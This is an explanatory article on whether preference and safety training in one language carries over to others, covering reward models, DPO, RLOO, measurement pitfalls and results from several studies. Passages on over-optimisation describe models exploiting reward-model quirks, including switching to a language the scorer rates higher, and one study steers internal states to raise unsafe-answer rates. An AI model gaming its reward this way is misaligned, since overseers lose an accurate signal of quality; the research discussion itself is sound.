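# Cross-lingual transfer of alignment: whether preference training in one language changes a model's behaviour in others

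## Preference training, and how transfer between languages is measured

Cross-lingual transfer of alignment is the spread of a trained behaviour from the language of training to other languages. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers or users prefer. (Translation researchers also use the word for matching words or vectors between languages.) Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama to answer helpfully and to decline dangerous requests. They do most of this training in English and a few other widely written languages, but people use the models in many more. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, note that the usual methods depend on large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human feedback, and that many languages have little of either. So it matters whether a model that learned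 in English to decline a harmful request will also decline it in Swahili.

### From raw text to a chat model

A chat model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word or word-piece in a large body of text. Most of that text is English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts the English share at 92.65% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 89.70% for Meta's Llama 2 and, by a rough estimate, 70% for Google's PaLM 2. The small remainder still gives a model some command of other languages, and trained behaviour cannot transfer to a language the model does not understand.

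The pretrained network continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers next train it on example requests paired with good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, which follows, a person compares two answers and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing an expert answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the standard sequence, in which supervised fine-tuning is followed by training a reward model on the comparisons and then by reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI's labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

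A reward model $r$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. Write $y_w$ for the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks the first:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

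Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. In other words it minimises, on average over all the pairs, the loss

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both scores does not change them.

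The chat model is then trained to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty, whose strength is set by a coefficient $\beta$, keeps the chat model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This is a reason for caution across languages, because a reward model trained only on English comparisons is outside its training distribution when it scores Swahili. A reward model can also be used without training the chat model, through best-of-n, which samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

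Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a separate reward model is unnecessary. They started from the penalised objective just described and wrote down the policy (the model, seen as a rule for choosing responses) that solves it exactly. The solution takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

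$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The sum $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the difference. What is left is called the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

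$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the result to supervised learning, since the preference data trains the chat model directly. The implicit reward is high for responses that training has made much more probable than under the reference model.

Suppose that, with $\beta = 0.1$, training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response in one pair by 2 (making it about 7.4 times as likely) and lowered that of the rejected response by 1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin is 0.3, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so most of the loss on this pair remains. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios and can fall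 even when both responses become less likely.

Because the implicit reward leaves out $Z(x)$, it can only rank responses to the same prompt. An English question and its Swahili translation are different prompts, each with its own $Z$, so a higher implicit reward for the English answer does not mean that the English answer is better. This matters for methods that reuse the implicit reward in other languages. For example, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) scores answers in other languages against the English version of the instruction.

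### Source, target and resource level

The source language is the one in which the alignment happened or from which the training signal came. The target language is the one in which the effect is wanted or measured. For example, *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model trained on English judgements to improve a model that writes Spanish, so English is the source and Spanish is the target. Transfer is zero-shot when the behaviour changes in a target language that had no alignment data of its own. Papers differ on how strictly they apply this definition. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues give the model supervised fine-tuning data in the target language and withhold only the preference data.

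An unseen language is one that the experimenters left out of the alignment data. Even a widely spoken language such as French is unseen if the alignment data contains only English and Chinese. The pretraining data usually includes the unseen language, often in large amounts.

How much text a language has is a separate question, and researchers commonly answer it with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. (Common Crawl itself publishes statistics on the languages in its archive.) A high-resource language has more than 1% of the archive, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Beyond English*, split off a fourth tier below 0.01%. These are some of their figures, with first- and second-language speakers counted together:

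| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Speakers (millions) | Tier in Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.9% | 1,452 | high |
| German | 5.9% | 134 | high |
| Vietnamese | 1.03% | 85 | high |
| Bulgarian | 0.29% | 8 | medium |
| Hindi | 0.16% | 602 | medium |
| Bengali | 0.093% | 272 | low |
| Swahili | 0.008% | 71 | extremely low |

Bulgarian has three times Bengali's share of the archive but about a thirty-fourth as many speakers. Languages near a boundary also change tier from one paper to another. Vietnamese has 0.99% in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) and counts as medium there. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) moves Bengali up to medium and Indonesian from medium to high. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) extends the medium tier down to 0.01%. Two papers that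 report results "for low-resource languages" may have no language in common, so it helps to check which languages each one lists.

Common Crawl is also only a proxy for the mix of languages in a given model's training data. *MEXA* (2024) notes that developers rarely document that mix in full, and that its proportions correlate only loosely with those of the web. Chinese makes up nearly 5% of Common Crawl but 0.13% of Llama 2's pretraining text, so it was a rare language for that model, whatever tier Common Crawl puts it in.

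The amount of web text is only one measure of a language's resources. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, reviewed how 150 papers used the term "low-resource". Data was the most common criterion, but others included money and politics, the number of speakers and trained linguists, basic software, and whether a community has any say in what engineers build for it. Languages with similar amounts of data can differ on all of these. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000, yet Cherokee has better digital support. The most relevant gap for alignment is in human preference judgements, which are scarce even in languages with plenty of web text. Wu and colleagues used a public collection of rated conversations but kept only English, Spanish and Russian, the three languages with the most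 data.

### What the measures count

The usual measure of general helpfulness is the win rate, which is the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's answer after preference training to its answer before. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Because the win rate compares the model only with its own earlier answers in the same language, it can be 65% in both English and Swahili even if the Swahili answers are still much worse than the English ones.

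Toxicity is the rate at which a model produces insulting or hateful text. Researchers generally measure it by having the model continue a fixed set of openings and scoring the continuations with a classifier. The largest multilingual set that Lemofouet and colleagues list, PolygloToxicityPrompts, has 425,000 openings in 17 languages.

To measure safety, researchers send a model harmful requests and record the unsafe-answer rate, the share that it answers instead of declining. Some papers call this compliance. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) defines compliance as everything that is not a refusal, and finds a rate of 24% for one model in Belarusian. A separate, stricter measure of successful harm gives 16% for the same model and language. The definition alone can account for such a gap, because a muddled or irrelevant reply also counts as compliance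 if it is not a refusal. Muddled replies are most common where the model is weakest, and one of the studies in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. Part of a high unsafe-answer rate in a rare language may therefore reflect the model's poor command of that language.

The unsafe-answer rate also needs to be reported with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Without it, a claim that safety has transferred is weak, because a model that declines every request has an unsafe-answer rate of zero but is useless.

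### Translation and model judges

Nearly all of these tests use machine translation, most often to translate English prompts into the target language. Translation can soften a harmful request or change what it asks for, so the model may face a different test in each language. Lemofouet and colleagues add that translated English prompts miss harms specific to a place. Ivanova dealt with the first problem by choosing languages whose translations she could check by hand, but few researchers can do this for a dozen languages.

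Translated training data can do more harm through its style than through translation errors. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on translated examples made summaries markedly worse. They then fine-tuned on original target-language examples that had been translated into the source language and back, which keeps the subject and genre and adds only translation errors. Most of the loss disappeared, so the larger part of it had come from a mismatch in style between the English and target-language datasets.

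The other weak point is the judge, which is now usually another language model. Wu and colleagues compared theirs, PaLM 2, with human raters on summaries. It agreed with them 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, while two human raters agreed with each other 63% and 67% of the time. The model was therefore about as good as a second person, but both languages have plenty of text, and researchers seldom have such a check for rarer ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 650 papers that mention model judges and finds only 33 on multilingual or low-resource settings, most of which rely on a single judge. It warns that model judges often overestimate quality in low-resource languages. In English, they are also known to favour long answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position.

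A judge can also grade the same answer differently in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests for this by having a model grade reference answers in many languages. These answers are correct by construction, so a sound judge would pass every one. The paper measures agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an unmodified judge had a kappa between 0.20 and 0.55 on six datasets. Higher agreement did not always mean higher accuracy, which was 56% on the dataset with the highest kappa and 74% on another with a kappa of 0.24.

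Random errors by a judge pull the measured win rate towards 50%, which can make transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose people would prefer the aligned model 70% of the time in both English and Swahili, and the judge picks the answer people would pick 80% of the time in English but 60% in Swahili. The measured win rates would be 62% in English and 54% in Swahili, even though transfer was complete.

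### When the measure decides the verdict

Even with perfect translation and a perfect judge, the measured amount of transfer depends on how it is calculated. For example, if safety training in English cuts a model's unsafe answers from 20% to 5% in English and from 60% to 48% in Swahili, the rate falls by 15 percentage points in English and 12 in Swahili, so transfer is 12/15, or 0.8. Relative to their starting values, the rates fall by 75% in English and 20% in Swahili, which makes transfer 0.27. The gap between the two languages also grows, from 40 points to 43.

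All three statements are true. The first measures how many harmful answers training prevented per hundred requests, the second how much of the problem it fixed in each language, and the third how the two groups of users compare in the harmful answers they still receive. If a paper reports only one ratio, readers can work out the other comparisons only if it also gives the four rates. Small test sets also make the ratio less reliable. A 5% rate on 100 requests is only five answers, so a handful of different replies would change the ratio substantially.

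Ivanova's study has a real case of this. She altered a model's internal states using a pattern taken from one language, and measured how far its unsafe-answer rate rose in another. With a pattern taken from Tajik and tested on Tajik, the rate afterwards was 92%, which looks like a powerful effect until one learns that it was 92% beforehand. She therefore divided each change by the room left for change,

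$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the unsafe-answer rate. The Tajik effect becomes zero. The pattern taken from English, which could add at most 8 points to the Tajik rate, turns out to have had a substantial effect. When the rate is falling, the room left is the starting rate itself, and the same correction gives the relative reduction of the Swahili example.

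### Controlled experiments and audits

Studies of transfer also differ in how well they can identify causes. In a controlled training experiment, researchers choose the languages of the training data and compare behaviour before and after. Wu and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model in each of six languages and applied each one to the other five. They compared all 30 source-target pairs with a model trained without the preference step. If Turkish summaries improve under a German reward model, the German judgements caused the improvement. *Multi-SFT* (2026) uses the same approach for supervised fine-tuning, comparing two data mixes that differ in their multilingual content. The more multilingual mix did better on multilingual benchmarks for seven of nine models, and the more English mix did better on English benchmarks, also for seven of nine.

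An audit measures a finished model's behaviour in several languages. It can show that users of one language get worse protection than users of another in the systems people actually use, but not why. If a commercial model declines harmful requests in Thai as reliably as in English, English training may have carried over, or the developer may have bought Thai safety data. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) notes that the developers of Mistral and GPT-4 have not disclosed their training mix. Meta has disclosed more about Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it supports eight languages, including Thai and Hindi. Its pretraining covered more languages, but it was not safety-tuned for use in the unsupported ones. An audit of Llama 3 in Thai therefore reveals little about transfer. An audit in Swahili, which is unsupported, comes closer to testing it, but a poor result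 could reflect either weak transfer or poor general ability in Swahili.

In controlled experiments, researchers have seldom assembled the pretraining text themselves, and web text may already contain polite refusals and chatbot transcripts in the supposedly unseen language. Comparing the model before and after preference training partly addresses this problem, but cannot rule out that the training only brought out behaviour the model had already learned in the target language. Controlled experiments also tend to use small models. The summarisation model in Wu and colleagues' experiment has 3.7 billion parameters, and a result at that size may not hold for the much larger systems that audits cover.

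## Reward models trained in one language and used in another

Preference judgements are scarce in most languages, so Wu and colleagues proposed scoring responses in one language with a reward model trained in another. They tested the method on summaries and dialogue.

### How the scorer crosses languages

The method needs a base model pretrained on both languages. To use English preferences to improve a Spanish model, for example, the developer fine-tunes the base model on example Spanish responses and separately trains a reward model on English judgements. The reward model is not trained on any rated Spanish text, but it can process Spanish. If it represents good English and good Spanish responses in similar ways, what it learned about quality in English should also apply in Spanish. The developer then optimises the fine-tuned Spanish model against the English reward model.

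Wu and colleagues trained their scorers on two kinds of judgement. For summaries they used Seahorse, a dataset in which people rated single summaries as good ($z=1$) or bad ($z=0$), so the scorer learned as an ordinary classifier with the loss

$$L = -z\log \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)$$

For dialogue they used OpenAssistant, in which people compared replies, and the Bradley-Terry loss.

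They also optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n with 64 responses per prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. The other was thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, which can shift the model's whole writing style towards what the scorer rewards.

Both ways only require the scorer to rank Spanish responses to the same prompt correctly, so its scores do not have to be comparable across languages. If the English scorer adds a constant $b$ to every Spanish response's score, the highest-scoring of the 64 stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the constant multiplies the ideal policy's weight for every response by the same factor, $\exp(b/\beta)$, which cancels when the weights are normalised.

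### Summaries in six languages and dialogue in three

The summarisation experiment used mT5-XL, a multilingual model from Google. These are the win rates for best-of-64, judged by the much larger PaLM-2-L. The rows give the language of the reward model and the columns the language of the summaries. The same-language cases are in bold.

| Scorer | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
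|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | **52.3** | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | **55.5** | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | **62.4** | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | **63.6** | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | **60.4** | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | **58.0** |

On this evidence, foreign scorers were as good as native ones. The 30 foreign pairs average 58.8% and the six native pairs 58.7%. Each scorer and each target language has the same weight in both averages, so the comparison does not favour strong scorers or easy targets.

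The target language made a large difference, though. Foreign scorers raised Russian summaries to 67% on average but left English ones at 50%. The four pairs that fell below 50% were all Russian or Vietnamese scorers applied to German or English.

Human judges, who saw only English and Spanish, rated the aligned models more favourably than PaLM-2-L did. For summaries, they preferred the aligned model in all 20 cross-lingual combinations (five reward models, two target languages and two optimisation methods), with win rates between 51.9% and 67.4%. The win rate averaged 58% for English summaries chosen by reward models trained in other languages, where PaLM-2-L's ratings had shown no gain.

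The dialogue experiment covered English, Spanish and Russian and used PaLM-2-XXS, a small model from the same family as the judge. Reinforcement learning hardly worked on this dataset even within one language, so the useful results come from best-of-n. The paper's headline figure, that people preferred aligned models in over 70% of cases at best, is a single result from this experiment, 71.4% for a Spanish scorer applied to English dialogue. It is based on about 100 prompts, so the 95% interval is roughly 62% to 80%. The English scorer applied to Spanish dialogue reached only 52.0%.

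An alternative is to translate the judgements and train a scorer in the target language. This gave 57.5% over the same 30 pairs, compared with 58.8% for direct transfer. The difference is small, but direct transfer also takes fewer resources, since one scorer serves every language.

The best source language is hard to predict. English was the best source in the table, but its scorer was trained on 14,031 ratings, while the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. A scorer's accuracy on held-out ratings was a poor predictor of how much it would help. The Vietnamese scorer was barely more accurate in its own language than always guessing the more common rating, and it was among the weakest sources in best-of-64. But under reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was the strongest of the six sources. Wu and colleagues also tested 123 features of grammar and sound to see whether related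 languages helped each other more. Four features were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### The over-optimisation explanation

In the table, the foreign scorer beat the native one in 17 of 30 pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can exploit the native scorer more easily. Every reward model picks up accidental patterns from its training data. Suppose the well-rated Spanish summaries happened to contain certain words more often than the badly rated ones. The Spanish scorer will then give higher scores to summaries with those words, and a model that writes Spanish can raise its score by using them more, without writing better summaries. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. A German scorer also picks up accidental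 patterns, but they involve German words, which a model writing Spanish rarely produces and so cannot exploit.

A reward model may plausibly rely less on individual words when it scores a language it wasn't trained on, but the evidence is thin. Wu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a reward model's scores from the words in a text, regardless of their order. The regression explained 65% of the variation in scores when the text was in the model's training language and 63% when it was in another language. The gap is only two points, and it may arise simply because the model has learned the words of its training language better and so responds to them more.

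Wu and colleagues also point out that foreign scorers beat native ones less often when the evaluator is the target-language reward model. But under best-of-n, that reward model picks the response it scores highest, so no foreign scorer could do better by this measure, with or without quirks. The weaker result for translated judgements fits the quirks explanation, since a scorer trained on Spanish translations would have Spanish quirks, but translation errors could explain it equally well, as they acknowledge. They also compared win rates with how far each model had drifted from its starting point and found no sign of over-optimisation.

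If native scorers were easier to exploit, they should also do worse on average, but they did not. Exploitation should be worst in reinforcement learning, which gives a model far more room to exploit a scorer than a choice among 64 responses does. Yet native scorers were slightly ahead there with GPT-4 as the judge, at 59.0% against 58.4%. Most of the individual foreign wins may need no special explanation, because scorers differ in quality and some foreign ones will be better than the native one. The English scorer, which had the most training ratings, accounts for five of the 17 wins.

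None of this rules out the mechanism. A native scorer probably understands its language better, and that advantage could hide a penalty of about the same size. To separate the two, researchers would need to optimise increasingly hard against native and foreign scorers and check whether people see quality fall earlier with the native ones.

### English judgements against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, make a stronger claim for English, calling it a lingua franca for reward models. They trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and compared them with reward models trained in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The base models were Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They tested the reward models on a translated version of RewardBench, an English benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response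 to each prompt. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better response higher, so guessing would score about 50%.

The English scorers did better than the target-language scorers in all eight comparisons. The paper reports an average gain of 3 to 4%, and the individual gains range from 2.6 to 6.0 points. However, the target-language training data was machine-translated from the same 86,000 English pairs, so the experiment does not show that English judgements are better than judgements collected from Korean or Chinese speakers. Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing that, because people had rated summaries in each language. In that experiment, the native and foreign averages were equal.

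The breakdown by category also suggests that translation partly explains the results. Averaged over the eight comparisons, the English scorers gained 11.7 points on reasoning, 2.4 on safety, 1.9 on difficult chat and nothing on ordinary chat. The reasoning category covers mathematics and programming, and machine translation can easily damage code. In ordinary Chinese chat, the English scorers did much worse than the Chinese ones, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen. The English-trained Llama scorer was right 54.7% of the time there, barely better than guessing.

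Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the models' internal states. They gave each scorer the same passage in five languages and stacked the five final internal states into a matrix. From its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_5$ they computed

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

When $f$ is close to 1, the five states all point in nearly the same direction, so the scorer has lost most of the distinctions the base model made. English training changed $f$ least and Korean training changed it most. The paper concludes that English preserves the base model's knowledge of all its languages. But the study used two base models, and its data in every language except English was translated, so the loss of distinctions could equally be an effect of training on translations.

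They then tested whether the advantage held in preference training. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a scorer picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs. Using the English scorer raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English scorer did better than the target-language scorer in three languages and tied with it in Chinese. English judgements are therefore the better choice for a developer whose only other option is machine translation.

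### Accuracy by language

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, tested a much wider range of scorers. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed prompts that depend on English, such as requests for rhymes. They compared classifiers of the kind discussed so far with chat models prompted to pick the better response, and with DPO-trained models whose implicit reward served as the score. Prompted chat models lost 3% on average relative to English, while the other two kinds lost more than 8%. These are the accuracies of four scorers:

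| Scorer | Kind | Portuguese | Chinese | Hebrew | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted | 83.9 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | 79.4 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit reward | 73.4 | 69.3 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | classifier | 75.2 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 56.3 |

The last of these scores responses usably well in Portuguese but performs close to chance in Hindi. Wu and colleagues did not test any language as poorly served as Hindi is here, so their results do not show that transfer would work for such a language.

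Newer reward models have closed much of the gap. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a multilingual model trained as a classifier on English preferences, averages 88.2% across the 23 languages (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026, *CROCO*). That is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024, and suggests that the older classifiers were weak largely because of their base models.

Higher accuracy on the benchmark may not make a scorer more useful in training. Gureja and colleagues leave that question open but note that in English the two do not always go together, and Wu and colleagues' results agree. Translated tests also reflect English speakers' preferences. *MENLO* (2025) avoids this with 6,423 human-annotated preference pairs in 47 language varieties, on which model judges still did worse than human annotators. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests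 reward models on knowledge and values from ten cultures. *mR3* (2025) uses the benchmark MM-Eval, which has a subset covering 122 languages, including rarer ones. Low-resource Indian languages have too little preference data to retrain scorers, so *Relic* (2025) tries to improve the scorers by adding a few examples to their input.

All these accuracies describe rankings within a language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared scores across languages by giving four reward models and four prompted judges the same content in 23 languages. Languages with less web text tended to receive higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81. The evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, but uncertainty did not explain the whole effect.

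This matters when a developer applies one threshold to every language. One Skywork model ranked safety responses correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but under a single threshold it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Correcting each language by a constant removed 61% of such gaps on average. Part of the remainder comes from shifts that vary between responses, which can also change the ranking within a language. In reinforcement learning with uncorrected scores, if the model being trained can choose which language to answer in, it could raise its reward by switching to one that the reward model gives higher scores.

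### Ranking a model's own responses

*CROCO* relies on rankings within a language. The model first writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the English-trained Skywork scorer rates them. The chosen response $y_c$ is the one with the highest score $R$. The rejected response $y_r$ is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt:

$$y_c = \arg\max_y R(x,y), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_y \big|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

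If the scores for a prompt average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the rejected response is the one closest to 4. Earlier work in English had found that a model learns more from such a response than from the worst one. DPO then trains the model on the pairs. Errors in translating the prompt affect both responses, so comparing them can still be useful, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a translated answer also trains the model to reproduce the answer's errors.

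Zhang and colleagues trained on seven high-resource European languages and, separately, on four low-resource ones (Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh). They also tested on Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish without training on them. On structured language tasks, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings (the seven high-resource languages, each trained alone and jointly with the others). The gains were mostly around one point, whereas supervised fine-tuning on translated data lowered scores in nearly every setting, by up to 9.9 points. In open-ended writing, a Qwen judge preferred the trained model in all seven high-resource languages, with win rates of 53.8% to 58.4%, and in the four low-resource ones.

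The results for the smaller model, aya-3B, are weaker. The paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14 settings on the structured tasks, but its table shows gains in seven, none larger than 0.6 points. The Qwen judge preferred the trained version in every language, while a second judge, Magistral, preferred the original in Danish and English. Magistral is less accurate on M-RewardBench (78.9% against Qwen's 90.8%), so its disagreement carries less weight, but the study had no human judges to resolve it.

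EuroLLM's largest losses were in Spanish (−1.3 points when trained alone) and Italian (−1.3 when trained jointly, after a gain of 3.6 alone). Bad rankings are an unlikely cause, because the scorer's accuracy on M-RewardBench is about 91% in both languages. Zhang and colleagues suspect the Italian translations, and the Italian average rests on only three datasets. The rankings are more doubtful in Danish, Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which M-RewardBench does not include, and for the models' own responses, which Zhang and colleagues did not check in any language. All 14 languages are European and use the Latin script, so the study does not show how well the scorer would work in Hindi or Hebrew, where older scorers did badly.

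Zhang and colleagues also tried online training in Danish, in which the scorer rates new responses as the model changes. Training on a fixed set of pairs gained about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They attribute online training's weaker result to the model exploiting the scorer's biases. If they are right, a model that writes Danish can exploit a scorer trained on English preferences, which should be difficult under Wu and colleagues' explanation. But the comparison covers only one language, and the online version used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

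## Helpfulness and toxicity after preference training in English

A developer who has a reward model that works in Spanish still has to train the chat model on Spanish prompts. Training it on English preferences alone would be simpler, if the improvement carried over to other languages. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether it does, one for helpfulness and one for toxicity. They suggest that reductions in toxicity carry over much better than gains in helpfulness.

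### Helpfulness in 23 languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, an open model from Cohere. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Aya had already had pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages, but not preference training. The "unseen" languages in this experiment are therefore ones Aya could already write.

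To build the preference data, the researchers machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models answered each prompt. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered in the prompt's language. Command, mainly an English model, answered in English, and a translation system translated its answer into the prompt's language. A Cohere reward model picked the better answer. It ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of cases, so outside English the pairs mostly taught the model being trained to avoid text that reads like a translation.

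Dang and colleagues compared four training sets. The first had 50,000 English prompts, the second had 10,000 each in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, and the third had about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages. These three sets are equal in size, so a difference between their results comes from the mix of languages. The fourth had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total.

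They trained on each set with DPO and also with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an online method in which the model writes $k$ new responses to each prompt during training. The reward model scores them, and each response gets an advantage equal to its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Dang and colleagues used $k=2$, so if the two scores are 7 and 4, the advantages are 3 and −3. RLOO needs only the prompts from the training set, because Aya writes the responses itself.

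GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. The table therefore gives the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points:

| Method | Training set | English | All 23 languages | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English, 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 5 languages, 50,000 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
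| DPO | 23 languages, 50,000 | 8.0 | 9.9 | – |
| DPO | 23 languages, 230,000 | 26.5 | 11.2 | – |
| RLOO | English, 50,000 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| RLOO | 5 languages, 50,000 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 50,000 | 16.0 | 16.0 | – |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 230,000 | 18.0 | 16.4 | – |

English-only DPO clearly improved the model in English but had almost no effect in other languages. Its 2.0-point gain in unseen languages is smaller than the sampling error of at least ±2.7 points. The 7.3-point gain from English-only RLOO is real but modest.

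The English column is based on only 200 prompts, so each figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Dang and colleagues conclude from it that English benefits from RLOO training in 23 languages (a rise from 9.0 to 16.0) and that DPO is more prone to interference between languages (a fall from 18.5 to 8.0), but both changes could easily be due to chance.

### What more languages add

Adding languages helped much more than adding data. With RLOO, going from one language to five raised the average gain from 7.5 to 18.6 points, with the number of prompts fixed at 50,000. Going from 50,000 to 230,000 prompts while keeping the same 23 languages added 0.4 points. With DPO, going from one language to 23 added 7.2 points, and the extra data added 1.3.

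The benefit also reached languages outside the training set. Working back from the reported averages, the training languages German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese gained about 13 points from five-language RLOO, while the 18 unseen languages gained 19. That difference is within sampling error, but there is no sign that a language had to be in the training set to benefit. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a model trained only in English can raise its score through behaviour that works only in English, whereas a model trained in five languages needs behaviour that works in all of them.

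A simpler possible explanation for DPO's gain from the extra languages is that pairs in those languages teach the model to avoid translated-sounding text. English pairs cannot teach this, because neither answer is a translation. However, RLOO gained more from the extra languages than DPO did, even though it does not train on the translated answers.

On summaries in 15 languages, RLOO's lead over the original model grew from 22.2 points with English training to 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with 23 languages. The DPO gains on this task are harder to trust because model judges tend to favour longer summaries. The best DPO model's summaries averaged 234 tokens (words or word-pieces), compared with 138 for the original model and 171 for the best RLOO model.

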